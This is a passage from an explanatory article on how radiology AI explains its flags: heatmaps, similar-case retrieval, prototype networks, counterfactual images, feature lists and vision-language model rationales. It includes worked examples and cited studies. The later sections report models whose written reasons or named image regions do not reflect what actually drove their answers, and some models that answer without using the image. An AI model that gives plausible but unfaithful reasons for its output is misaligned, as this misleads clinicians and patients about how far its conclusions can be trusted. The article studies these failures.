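A hospital or developer can find this shortcut more reliably by comparing the system's sensitivity in pneumothorax patients with and without a drain, and by measuring its false-flag rate in patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain. These checks require records of who had a drain, but they don't require heatmaps. Another test is to cover the drain on the image and see whether the output changes, provided that a similar cover is tried elsewhere on the image as a control. Heatmaps are most useful earlier, when someone looking through several hundred of them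 notices that many of the hot spots lie on tubes and decides to check. One remedy is to change the training data. The study that the European Society of Radiology discusses used X-rays with the relevant places marked, to try to reduce the effect of the tubes.

### A pointer to the finding or evidence for the flag

A heatmap can be useful as a pointer even if it doesn't faithfully show what drove the flag. If it leads a radiologist to a nodule she would have missed, it has helped her, even if the network's reasons were poor. The radiologists in the Hyderabad audit may have had this use in mind when they preferred the broader maps.

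A heatmap used as a pointer needs different tests, which should measure how often it leads readers to the finding, how often it points to an area with no finding, and whether readers find more disease with it. The case for heatmaps as pointers is not especially strong. They locate an enlarged heart very well, but radiologists don't need help finding the heart. They need more help with small findings, where the gap between heatmaps and people was largest in the 2022 benchmark.

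The argument fails when the same heatmap is also used as evidence that the flag is right. Promotional language often combines the two uses. The Radiological Society of North America's catalogue entry for *Attention-based Saliency Maps for Pneumothorax Classification using Vision Transformers* (2023) presents the maps as an aid to detecting pneumothorax and as a way to "reveal model focus and potential biases". A study could support the first claim by showing that the maps lead readers to the disease, but the second would need evidence that the maps change when what drives the model's output changes.

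Confusing the two uses can lead a radiologist to count the same evidence twice. On the invented chest X-ray, the heatmap draws her attention to the right upper lobe, where she notices a faint 9 mm shadow. She did not find the spot independently of the software, because she looked there in response to the heatmap. Ribs and vessels overlap throughout the chest, so a close look almost anywhere will turn up some kind of shadow. Her agreement with the heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the shadow is a nodule.

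A heatmap can still help a radiologist catch a wrong flag if she uses it only to find the flagged area. For example, if it marks a shadow near the first rib, she can follow the rib to its end, see that the shadow continues into the bone, and dismiss the flag. She rejects the flag using her knowledge of anatomy, and would have reached the same conclusion from a plain box around the shadow.

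## Similar cases, typical examples and altered images

A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a shadow in the right upper lobe, but it doesn't show how similar shadows turned out in other patients or what would have to be different for the flag to disappear. Some systems try to fill these gaps by showing the flagged image next to a past case from an archive, a typical example from the training data, or an altered copy of the patient's own X-ray.

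### Finding similar cases

Doctors already search for similar cases by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, a doctor with a doubtful scan usually types a suspected diagnosis into a search engine. Content-based image retrieval searches with the image itself. A network converts the flagged region into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with the stored vectors of past cases. A common measure of the distance between two vectors *a* and *b* is:

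*d*(*a*, *b*) = √ Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

The system then displays the nearest cases, often five, with the diagnosis that a biopsy or follow-up later confirmed.

The information encoded in the vector determines which cases count as near. Suppose a vector has one number for the size of a spot, one for how irregular its margin is, and one for whether a portable bedside machine took the X-ray. The table compares the invented 9 mm spot with two past cases, first without the number for the machine and then with it.

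| | Size | Margin | Bedside machine | Distance without machine | Distance with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged spot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | | |
| Case A, an old scar | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Case B, a cancer | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Adding the machine to the comparison changes the nearest case from the scar to the cancer, although the spot itself is the same. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, most of them unnamed, so a radiologist can't check them this way. A 9 mm spot is also a tiny part of an X-ray, so when the vector represents the whole image, the nearest cases may simply be patients with a similar build and heart size.

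Many systems compare images using vectors from the network that raised the flag. If the network computes its raw output from an image's vector *h* in a single final layer, as *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, the outputs for two images differ by at most the length of *w* times the distance between their vectors. Very close neighbours therefore get nearly the same score. If the network has given a rib end a score of 0.82, its closest neighbours will also have high scores, and many will look like nodules.

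The resemblance therefore adds little to the score. The confirmed diagnoses add new information, but only if the archive includes past false flags. An archive containing only cancers would return five cancers for every flag, whether or not the flag was correct. An archive that also contains rib ends and scars can show that the network often errs on shadows of this kind. Vectors from a separately trained network would give more independent evidence, but they would no longer help explain why the first network raised the flag.

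### Five neighbours, three cancers

Suppose the display shows five past cases for the invented spot, and three of them, or 60%, were cancers. That figure probably overstates the chance that the spot is cancer, because teaching and research archives usually contain a far higher share of cancers than a clinic sees. It would be a reasonable first estimate if the archive held every flagged spot from the radiologist's own clinic.

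If half of the archive's cases are cancers, then retrieving three cancers and two benign cases as similar to a flagged spot is only slightly more cancer than expected, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 1 in 12 flagged spots at the clinic is cancer, that ratio raises the probability of cancer from about 8% to only about 12%. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to check that the reference cases represent the relevant patient population.

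Five cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of similar spots, the true share of cancers could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Two of the three cancer X-rays may come from the same patient. The software also returns five cases even when nothing in the archive is much like the new image, so the display should show each case's distance from the new image or leave out distant matches.

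The individual cases are more useful than the count. If the shadow in one benign neighbour turned out to be the end of the first rib, the radiologist can look for the same thing on the current X-ray. Showing her the closest cancers next to the closest false flags would make this comparison easier than a single list.

### What retrieval has done for readers

People don't agree closely on which images look similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the five CT scans that a system retrieved for each of 50 patients with obstructive lung disease. One gave 53.2% of the scans a similarity score of 4 or 5, and the other gave 76.4%. Similarity also fell quickly down the list. On average, 81% of the first matches scored 4 or 5, compared with 65% of the third matches.

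The largest improvement in diagnosis comes from *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, a 2021 study of 50 CT scans showing various lung diseases. The reader marked an abnormal area, and the software returned diseases with similar patterns. Three novices diagnosed 18%, 28% and 44% of the cases correctly without help, and 84%, 82% and 90% with it. However, they always read the scans without help first, and the software included a textbook and filters for clinical information such as smoking, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the similar images.

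More experienced readers gained less from image retrieval software. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* tested eight radiologists on 108 chest CT scans, with the software available for half of the readings. Reading time fell by 31.3% with the software. Accuracy was 42.2% with it and 34.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.083). In a smaller study from 2025, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, three readers assessed 28 patients. When they had to use the software, reading time fell from 104 to 54 seconds, but time spent on research rose from 31 to 81 seconds, so they apparently spent the saved time searching.

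In the three diagnostic studies, readers knew that the lungs were diseased and had to name the disease. A radiologist reviewing a flagged nodule must first decide whether there is a nodule. None of the studies tested whether similar cases help a reader reject a false flag, so they support using similar cases for reference but not to justify a flag.

### How a prototype network adds up its evidence

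A prototype network compares images as part of calculating its score, whereas retrieval searches for similar cases after the score has been produced. During training, the network learns a small set of prototypes, which are vectors for typical image patches. It then scores a new image by how closely its patches match them. *ProtoPNet*, a 2019 network for classifying photographs of birds, established the approach.

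Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, adapted it to masses on mammograms. Their system, IAIA-BL, divides the region around a mass into a 14×14 grid and computes a vector for each of the 196 cells. For prototype *p*ⱼ and the vector *f*ₗ of cell *l*, the similarity is:

*d* = ‖*p*ⱼ − *f*ₗ‖²

similarity = log [(*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)]

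Here *d* is the squared distance between the two vectors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is about 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. The system averages the highest few similarities for each prototype, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds the results.

A prototype network for chest X-rays might have one prototype for a nodule, with a weight of 1, and one for a rib end, with a weight of −1. If the invented spot is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the nodule prototype and 0.7 from the rib prototype, the similarities are about 2.40 and 0.89. The raw output is 2.40 − 0.89 = 1.51, which gives a score of 0.82. The radiologist would see both prototypes and their contributions next to the spot. Unlike an ordinary Grad-CAM map, this display includes the evidence against the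 flag.

IAIA-BL first uses its prototypes to describe the mass's margin. It has four for circumscribed (sharply defined) margins, three for indistinct margins and four for spiculated margins, which have thin lines radiating outwards. It then converts the three margin scores into a malignancy value:

malignancy value = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

To get a probability, the model subtracts 155 from the malignancy value, divides by 100 and applies the logistic function. For example, invented margin scores of −6, −4 and 10 give a malignancy value of 196 and a probability of 60%.

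A radiologist can see what she disagrees with in this rule, which she can't do with a heatmap. Barnett and colleagues consider the rule consistent with medical knowledge because spiculation raises the probability of malignancy. But the rule also counts an indistinct margin as evidence of a benign mass, whereas radiologists generally consider such margins suspicious. The weight on indistinct margins may be an artefact of how the three scores vary together, or of a small dataset.

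### What the mammography system achieved

*IAIA-BL* (2021), a longer version of the paper, reports that the first attempt, using ProtoPNet, classified mammograms accurately but relied on regions without relevant medical information. The researchers then had a radiologist mark the parts of the margin that mattered on 30 images, and penalised prototypes during training for matching anything outside the marked areas.

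On the test images, IAIA-BL classified margins about as well as an ordinary network, with an average AUC of 0.951 against 0.947. Of the most strongly matching 5% of each prototype's map, 94% lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. A stricter test counted only the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked as relevant, and IAIA-BL's figure fell to 41%. It still did better than the other methods, but they had not been trained in the same way to locate the evidence.

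For predicting malignancy, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists' own estimates. The uncertainty ranges overlapped because the test set had only about 77 images. The researchers had also excluded 579 of the original 1,136 masses because other tissue obscured their margins, which removed many of the hardest cases.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that a radiologist can reject a prediction when the system's reasoning looks wrong, but they did not test this with readers. Prinster and colleagues provide related evidence from a trial with physicians that compared boxes with typical examples, but they did not test Barnett and colleagues' system.

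### When a match does not look like one

A prototype explanation is faithful in one sense, because the network computes its score from the displayed similarities. But the network measures similarity between vectors, while the radiologist compares pictures. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used bird photographs to show that images can look alike to a person when the network scores them as dissimilar, or the reverse.

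One experiment added noise to a photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's belly, with very high similarity.

The second experiment needed no deliberate tampering. The researchers saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The network then rated an uncompressed photograph of one of those species as much less similar to the prototype than a compressed version, although the two looked almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but the display did not show this.

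Something similar could happen in radiology if a cancer centre compressed its images differently from a screening clinic. The network might match a new mass to a cancer prototype partly because of the compression. The radiologist would see the two masses side by side and assume their shape explained the match. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only bird images, but they argue the problem is more serious in medical imaging, where people are less able to notice an absurd match.

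Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes other variants, including prototypes that can change shape and the use of several training images to illustrate one concept. Seeing several images makes it easier for a radiologist to work out what a prototype represents. GRAPE can also pull each prototype's vector towards the vector of a written description of the finding.

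GRAPE's best prototype maps still usually missed the lesion on X-rays with active tuberculosis. Their peaks fell inside the marked area 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network. That version of GRAPE did not use the written descriptions and was much less accurate than an ordinary network, scoring 0.845 against 0.993 on F1, a measure of classification performance on which 1 is perfect. A version trained for accuracy nearly matched the ordinary network, but its peaks fell inside the lesion only 9.1% of the time.

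Another remedy is to give each prototype a narrower meaning. *FunnyNodules* (2025), a dataset for testing explanations, covers networks that compare one attribute at a time, such as the spiculation of a lung nodule. A tester can check whether the chosen prototype is as spiculated as the new nodule, and whether the prototypes alone lead to the right diagnosis. These checks can detect a mismatch before radiologists use the software.

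A prototype display would be most useful for a falsely flagged spot if the matched patch showed something visibly different, such as a tube or the edge of the film. If the spot is a rib end that resembles a nodule, the patch will probably look like the spot, and the explanation will look as good as one for a correct flag.

### Altering the image until the flag disappears

A counterfactual image is a version of the patient's X-ray with just enough changed to alter the network's output. For a flag, the software looks for the smallest change that takes the score below the threshold. If *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *s* the score and *t* the threshold, the task is:

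minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to *s*(*x*′) < *t*

In practice, software often minimises a single quantity that penalises both a score above the threshold and a large change:

max(0, *s*(*x*′) − *t*) + β × distance(*x*, *x*′)

The constant β sets how strongly the software avoids large changes.

On its own, this method produces useless explanations, because the smallest change is usually a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a radiologist. The software must therefore also keep the image realistic. A barely visible change can also be enough to remove a flag when the score is close to the threshold, as with the invented spot, which scores 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80. Most systems therefore aim for a larger drop in the score.

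Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual can show whether a nodule's irregular margin raised or lowered the score. If smoothing the margin lowers the score, the irregularity had raised it.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, keep the image realistic with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress X-rays and rebuild them. The encoder turns the X-ray into a shorter vector *h*, and the decoder *D* turns such a vector back into an image. The method calculates how the classifier's output *f* changes with each number in *h*, then moves *h* along that gradient:

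*h*(λ) = *h* + λ × ∂*f*(*D*(*h*)) / ∂*h*

*x*′(λ) = *D*(*h*(λ))

A positive λ exaggerates the features that raised the score, and a negative λ reduces them. For example, if *h* is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), a λ of −2 gives (1.4, 1.2). The decoder generates an X-ray from these new numbers. Cohen and colleagues repeat this for a range of λ values and join the images into a short looping video. They choose the range so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other.

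### Two radiologists and 240 flags

Cohen and colleagues tested the videos on wrong flags as well as right ones, which few studies of explanations do. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each assessed 240 chest X-ray predictions, half of them false positives, covering six findings. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5, once with three kinds of gradient heatmap and once with the video and a map of the changes.

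Radiologists' average confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the video (*p* = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher, which could easily be chance. The video therefore widened the gap in confidence between correct and wrong flags by only about a tenth of a point, and it did not make the radiologists more suspicious of wrong flags overall. The study did not measure diagnoses or include a condition without an explanation.

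The results were better for some findings. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), which breaks down the same experiment by finding, reports that for masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points on correct predictions and fell by 0.15 on false ones. Each figure comes from about 40 ratings, and with six findings to compare, one could look good by chance. Another plausible explanation is that the network sometimes misclassified a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, as a mass, and the video made the error obvious by showing the port shrink as the score fell.

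One radiologist also suspected that the network sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube. A video can expose such a shortcut even if nobody suspected it, because the changes follow the classifier's gradient. A rib end mistaken for a nodule is harder to expose, because the spot would fade as the score fell, just as a real nodule would.

### Newer image generators

Diffusion models produce sharper images than simple autoencoders. During training, software adds noise to real images in small steps, and a network learns to remove it. The trained network can turn noise into a new image. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on healthy mammograms and used it to replace lesions with normal-looking tissue. At every step of generation, the software restores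 the original pixels outside a marked box, so only the tissue inside the box changes.

A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The altered ones scored slightly lower for realism and for how healthy the tissue in their boxes looked. In a second assessment, six radiologists tended to find larger erased areas less convincing. Garcia and colleagues made the altered images as extra training data for classifiers and did not test whether the images help a radiologist judge a flag.

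The same technique could still test the invented flag by replacing the 9 mm spot with normal lung. This would be a better test than covering the spot with a grey square, because the altered image would look like a real X-ray. If the score stayed at 0.82, the network must have relied on something else. If the score fell to 0.10, the spot contributed to it but could still be a rib end.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their model, RadCF, changes a named attribute, such as the presence of a medical device, and is designed to leave the rest of the X-ray unchanged. They report that its images can be used to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. To check for the chest-drain shortcut, a developer could generate versions of an X-ray with and without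 the drain and compare the classifier's pneumothorax scores. The developer would have to suspect the drain first, which Latent Shift does not require.

### Changes that come from the generator

An altered image depends on two networks, the classifier and the generator that draws the image. The generator can add or remove anatomy for reasons unrelated to the flag. Suppose most of its training images with nodules came from older patients with large hearts. When it removes a nodule, it may also draw a smaller heart, and a radiologist could wrongly conclude that the classifier had based its flag on the heart.

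Cohen and colleagues found that passing an X-ray through their autoencoder lowered the classifier's output even without any deliberate change to the image. The average drop was 0.12 for images with the disease and 0.04 for images without it. A drop of 0.12 would lower the invented spot's score from 0.82 to 0.70, below the threshold. The size of the compressed vector also affected the explanation, even though the classifier stayed the same. Small features such as ribs disappeared when the vector was very short, and the changes became spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease when it was long.

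Newer generators have not eliminated the problem. Xing and colleagues used RadCF to change the direction from which an X-ray appeared to have been taken, then checked the results with separate classifiers. The direction was right in 99.6% of the images, but the classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) agreed with the original label in only 72.6%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by that classifier, but the generator may also have added or removed fluid in the images.

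Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. Their alternative, which uses no generator, starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. It identifies a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough for that label, then moves pixel values in a small area of the healthy image towards the values of those pixels until the classifier's output changes.

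The researchers applied this to brain MRI scans and photographs of skin lesions. Every change comes from evidence that the classifier responded to, but the altered image may not look like real disease. The method shows what would turn a negative result into a positive one, whereas explaining a flag requires the reverse, so it is better suited to investigating a missed tumour than to justifying a flagged nodule. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues leave the question of its usefulness to clinicians for future work.

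When a system uses a generator, a developer can separate the two networks' effects by also scoring the rebuilt image before anything else in it is altered. If the original scores 0.82, the rebuilt image 0.70 and the version without the nodule 0.30, then removing the nodule accounts for 0.40 of the 0.52 drop. If the heart has also changed, the developer can restore it and score the image again. A radiologist with a full worklist is unlikely to run these checks. Developers have more time for them, and more to gain, when they are looking for shortcuts the model has learned before the product reaches the clinic.

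## Explanations in words: named features and written reasons

Radiologists justify a diagnosis in words. For the invented chest X-ray, a radiologist might describe a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe with a spiculated margin and no calcification, and conclude that it is suspicious. Software can give similar reasons by scoring a fixed list of named features and calculating the diagnosis from those scores, or by using a language model to write free text. The free text may have little connection with how the software calculated the diagnosis.

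### Predicting features before the diagnosis

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first scores each named feature in the image between 0 and 1. To train it, developers need images on which radiologists have recorded whether each nodule is spiculated, calcified and so on. A second, much simpler model then combines the scores into a diagnosis. The scores are the bottleneck because they are the only information about the image that the second model receives.

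Suppose such a system estimates whether the invented nodule is malignant, using this rule:

log-odds = −2 + 2.5 × spiculated + 1 × upper lobe − 3 × calcified

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of cancer, and the logistic function converts them to a probability. The weights are invented, but their signs match ordinary radiological knowledge. Spiculation and an upper-lobe position make cancer more likely, and calcification makes it less likely.

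| Feature | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.00 |
| Spiculated | 0.9 | 2.5 | +2.25 |
| Upper lobe | 1 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Calcified | 0.1 | −3 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.95 |

A total of 0.95 gives a probability of 0.72. The radiologist zooms in and decides that the supposed spicules are small blood vessels crossing the edge of a smooth nodule. When she changes "spiculated" to 0, the total falls to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21. She can also question the weights, such as IAIA-BL's odd weight for indistinct margins.

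A feature list helps her reject a wrong flag when one of the features is visibly wrong, but not when every feature is right and the diagnosis is still wrong. An old tuberculosis scar can have a spiculated margin and often lies in an upper lobe. If it hasn't calcified, the system would give it the same 0.72 as a cancer, for the same reasons.

The list may also omit the feature that matters. If the spot is a rib end, the network still has to score its margin and calcification, because the list has no entry for whether the shadow continues into a rib. Developers could add that feature with a large negative weight, but they would have to think of it and then pay radiologists to label it.

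### What can leak through a feature score

A score named "spiculated" can contain information about something other than spiculation. This often happens when developers train both stages together, because training then adjusts the feature network to improve the diagnosis as well as the feature labels. It therefore favours any small change in the "spiculated" score that helps predict cancer, even if the change has nothing to do with the margin.

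For example, suppose the training X-rays came from a cancer centre and a screening clinic, and the centre's images have slightly higher contrast. Two patients have equally spiculated nodules in the upper lobe. The network gives "spiculated" a score of 0.95 on the image from the cancer centre and 0.80 on the one from the clinic. If their other scores are the same, the probabilities of malignancy are 75% and 67%. A radiologist who checks the list agrees with the high spiculation score in both cases, but she can't see that part of the score reflects where the patient had the X-ray.

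Leakage also interferes with corrections. If she confirms the spiculation by setting both scores to 1, both probabilities become 77% and the hidden information about the hospital disappears. That may be an improvement, but the system's published accuracy was measured on scores that included the hidden information, so it may not hold for corrected ones.

Training the feature network first, on feature labels alone, means that training no longer favors encoding extra information in the scores. Some extra information can still leak through, because the network's spiculation scores may be more certain for larger nodules or sharper images. Developers can block much of this leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage. In the worked example, rounding raises the probability from 72% to 82%, because it also discards legitimate uncertainty about the margin and the calcification.

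Another check is to give the second stage the radiologists' feature labels instead of the network's scores. If the diagnosis becomes much less accurate, the scores probably contained information that their names don't describe.

Many products display features without calculating the diagnosis from them. MammoScreen 5 shows a lesion type next to each mark's suspicion score, but that doesn't prove the software used the lesion type to compute the score. If a prediction depends partly on something other than the listed features, nodules with similar features can get different predictions, as some readers apparently noticed in the experiment by Ewals and colleagues. A feature list is a faithful explanation only if the features determine the output. Radiologists have to learn from the manufacturer whether they do, because the screen looks the same either way.

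### How a vision-language model writes a reason

Vision-language models have no fixed list of features. Given the X-ray and the question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer) = P(*y*₁ | image, question) × P(*y*₂ | image, question, *y*₁) × …

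Here *y*₁ is the first token and *y*₂ is the second. Each token depends on the image, the question and all the text so far, but the formula does not set how much each of these affects it.

Suppose a model is asked whether the invented X-ray shows a nodule, and it writes, "Yes, there is a rounded opacity in the right upper lobe." The model produced "Yes" before the reason, so the reason cannot have caused the answer. Once "Yes" is in the text, "rounded opacity" is a likely continuation because radiology reports often describe nodules that way. The model could write the same phrase about a rib end, or about an X-ray with no visible spot.

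Developers can instead prompt the model to reason step by step before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. The reasoning can then influence the answer, since the model calculates each token of the answer from the text before it. But the answer may depend mainly on the image or the wording of the question and be the same whatever the reasoning contains. A tester can check this by changing "spiculated" to "smooth" where the reasoning describes a nodule's margin, then letting the model finish. If the model still concludes that the nodule is malignant, the description of the margin probably made little difference.

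*CheXthought* cites earlier evidence that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but has little connection to the model's internal computations. It also notes that most of these models learn from X-rays paired with labels or finished reports, which leave out how the radiologist reached the conclusion. A model trained on such material learns how radiologists phrase their findings, so its text sounds plausible whether or not it is faithful.

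### Models that answer without using the X-ray

A written reason about an X-ray can't explain an answer that would have been the same without the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested how often systems give such answers. They asked eight systems with public weights 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most were about whether a finding was present, and the rest were about whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. Five systems received the X-ray and the question. Two language models received only the question, and an ordinary image classifier, RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray.

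The researchers kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap, the new patient had the same status for the finding, so a correct answer should have stayed the same. In the other, the status was the opposite, so the answer should have changed. The table counts only answers that were correct on the original X-ray. Its last column covers the 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the image. It shows the average of sensitivity and specificity, so that always answering "Yes" scores 50%.

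| System | Changed when the status was the same | Changed when the status was the opposite | Accuracy on all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
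| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 55.3% | 53.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" whenever it gave an answer. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. Both models were less accurate overall than the version of MedGemma that never received an X-ray. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, this text-only model scored 91.8%, beating Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 percentage points. A program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100% on those questions, so the text-only model's high score is not evidence of diagnostic skill.

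The other three models in the upper part of the table did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the finding's status was reversed. Some of these unchanged answers must be ordinary errors in interpreting the new X-ray, because RAD-DINO, which can't read the question, also kept about 40% of its correct answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the three models ignored the X-ray half of the time.

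Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. A black rectangle of the same size at a matched position elsewhere changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%. Covering the marked area therefore changed more answers in all three models, but the difference was small for Qwen. In most cases the model still answered "Yes" with the marked area covered. The evidence may sometimes have extended beyond the rectangle, and in 176 of the 452 cases the radiologist had marked more than one area but the researchers covered only one.

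The models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked area, so a radiologist could not have inferred from a confident tone that the model had based its answer on the disease. Dependence on the image also varied by finding. When the finding's status was reversed, the systems that used the image changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed fewer than 6% for atelectasis.

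Every system kept the same classification on 1,380 questions from a second collection of X-rays. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems. The main experiment asked for one-word answers, so it did not test written reasons directly. But if none of these changes to the X-ray alters a model's answer, as with LLaVA-Med-7B, a sentence the model writes about the patient's lung cannot be the reason for that answer. Lotfinia and colleagues also cite an older study of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, on clinical image challenges. More than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed rationale, and most of the flaws were in understanding the image.

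### Tying words to places on the image

The simplest way to link an answer to a location is to ask the model which part of the image supports it. Xiong and colleagues tested this on cases where they had already confirmed that a marked area determined the model's answer. The areas the models named overlapped very little with the confirmed ones, with an average IoU of 8.2%, 2.5% and 7.6% on three collections of chest X-rays. Adding a segmentation program, which outlines structures on an image, raised these figures to 37.6%, 8.3% and 21.8%. Part of the problem may therefore have been that the models struggled to state locations precisely, but the area a model names is still poor evidence of what determined its answer.

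Their alternative, MedFocus, locates regions in the image instead of relying on the model's account. It starts with a normal X-ray on which 11 regions, such as the heart and each lung, are already outlined. To find these regions in a new patient's X-ray, it treats brightness as a material and calculates the most efficient way to move it from the normal X-ray to the new one. This method, unbalanced optimal transport, allows the total brightness to change, which is necessary because fluid around a lung adds brightness. A segmentation program then tidies the outlines.

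Next, MedFocus blacks out a rectangle around one region at a time and measures how much less likely the model's original text becomes:

Δ = Σₜ max(0, log *p*ₜ − log *p*′ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t* with the original X-ray, and *p*′ₜ is its probability with the region hidden. Suppose the model answered "Yes" to the nodule question with a probability of 0.80. Hiding the right lung lowers this to 0.30, so Δ is log(0.80 / 0.30), or about 0.98. Hiding the heart lowers it to 0.76, for a Δ of about 0.05. MedFocus would draw a box around the right lung and name it as the region that mattered most. It also tests some combinations, such as both lungs together. If no region reduces the relative probability, *e*^(−Δ), below 0.75, MedFocus does not attribute the answer to any single region and marks the whole image instead.

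For a longer text, the same calculation shows which words depended on the region. If hiding the right lung makes "opacity" much less likely but doesn't change the probability of "spiculated", the model probably didn't base its description of the margin on that lung. A radiologist could then discount "spiculated" even if she accepted the rest of the sentence.

The sum has a weakness on long texts because it includes every small drop but no rises. A hundred tokens that each lose 0.01 in log-probability give a Δ of 1, which is well past the cut-off even though no single token's probability changed noticeably. Leaving out the rises also removes evidence against the answer, as ordinary Grad-CAM does.

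For direct yes-or-no answers, MedFocus had an average IoU of 54.3%, 33.0% and 14.9% on the three collections, compared with 39.2%, 22.7% and 13.6% for the best of 11 existing methods on each. The gain was largest on ImaGenome, probably partly because that collection also supplied the 11 regions and the normal X-ray. The comparison was also easier to win than it sounds, because on two of the collections the best existing method marked virtually all of the confirmed area but also much outside it, which suggests that it often marked nearly the whole image.

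On the invented X-ray, "right lung" would be a correct but unhelpful explanation. The region contains the suspected nodule, several rib ends and many blood vessels, and the radiologist already knows that a nodule in the right upper lobe is in the right lung. Xiong and colleagues note that developers could add smaller regions if they had reliable outlines for them. They tested only questions the model had answered correctly, so their results don't show whether the explanation would look different for a wrong flag.

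*CheXthought* instead collects reasons that people have already connected to places on the image. Its 501 radiologists and trainees, from 71 countries, interpreted chest X-rays aloud while moving a cursor over the areas they were describing, and software matched each part of the transcript to the cursor's position. The dataset contains 103,592 spoken interpretations of 50,312 X-rays, with a median length of 117 words. According to *CheXthought*, this human reasoning was more accurate and better connected to the image than reasoning from leading models, and models trained on it became better at classifying disease and at basing their text on the image.

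Training on such material should make the words and the marked place agree more often. It can't guarantee that either one produced the answer, because a model can learn to imitate a radiologist's explanation as well as the conclusion. Testing whether one did still requires changing the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues did.

### Three formats of advice for 101 radiologists

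*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on written reasons. In it, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case included a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

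The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three received advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, each in a different format. In the plain format, 24 radiologists received one diagnosis with little or no explanation. In the differential format, 30 received a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. In the step-by-step format, 23 received one diagnosis with detailed reasoning.

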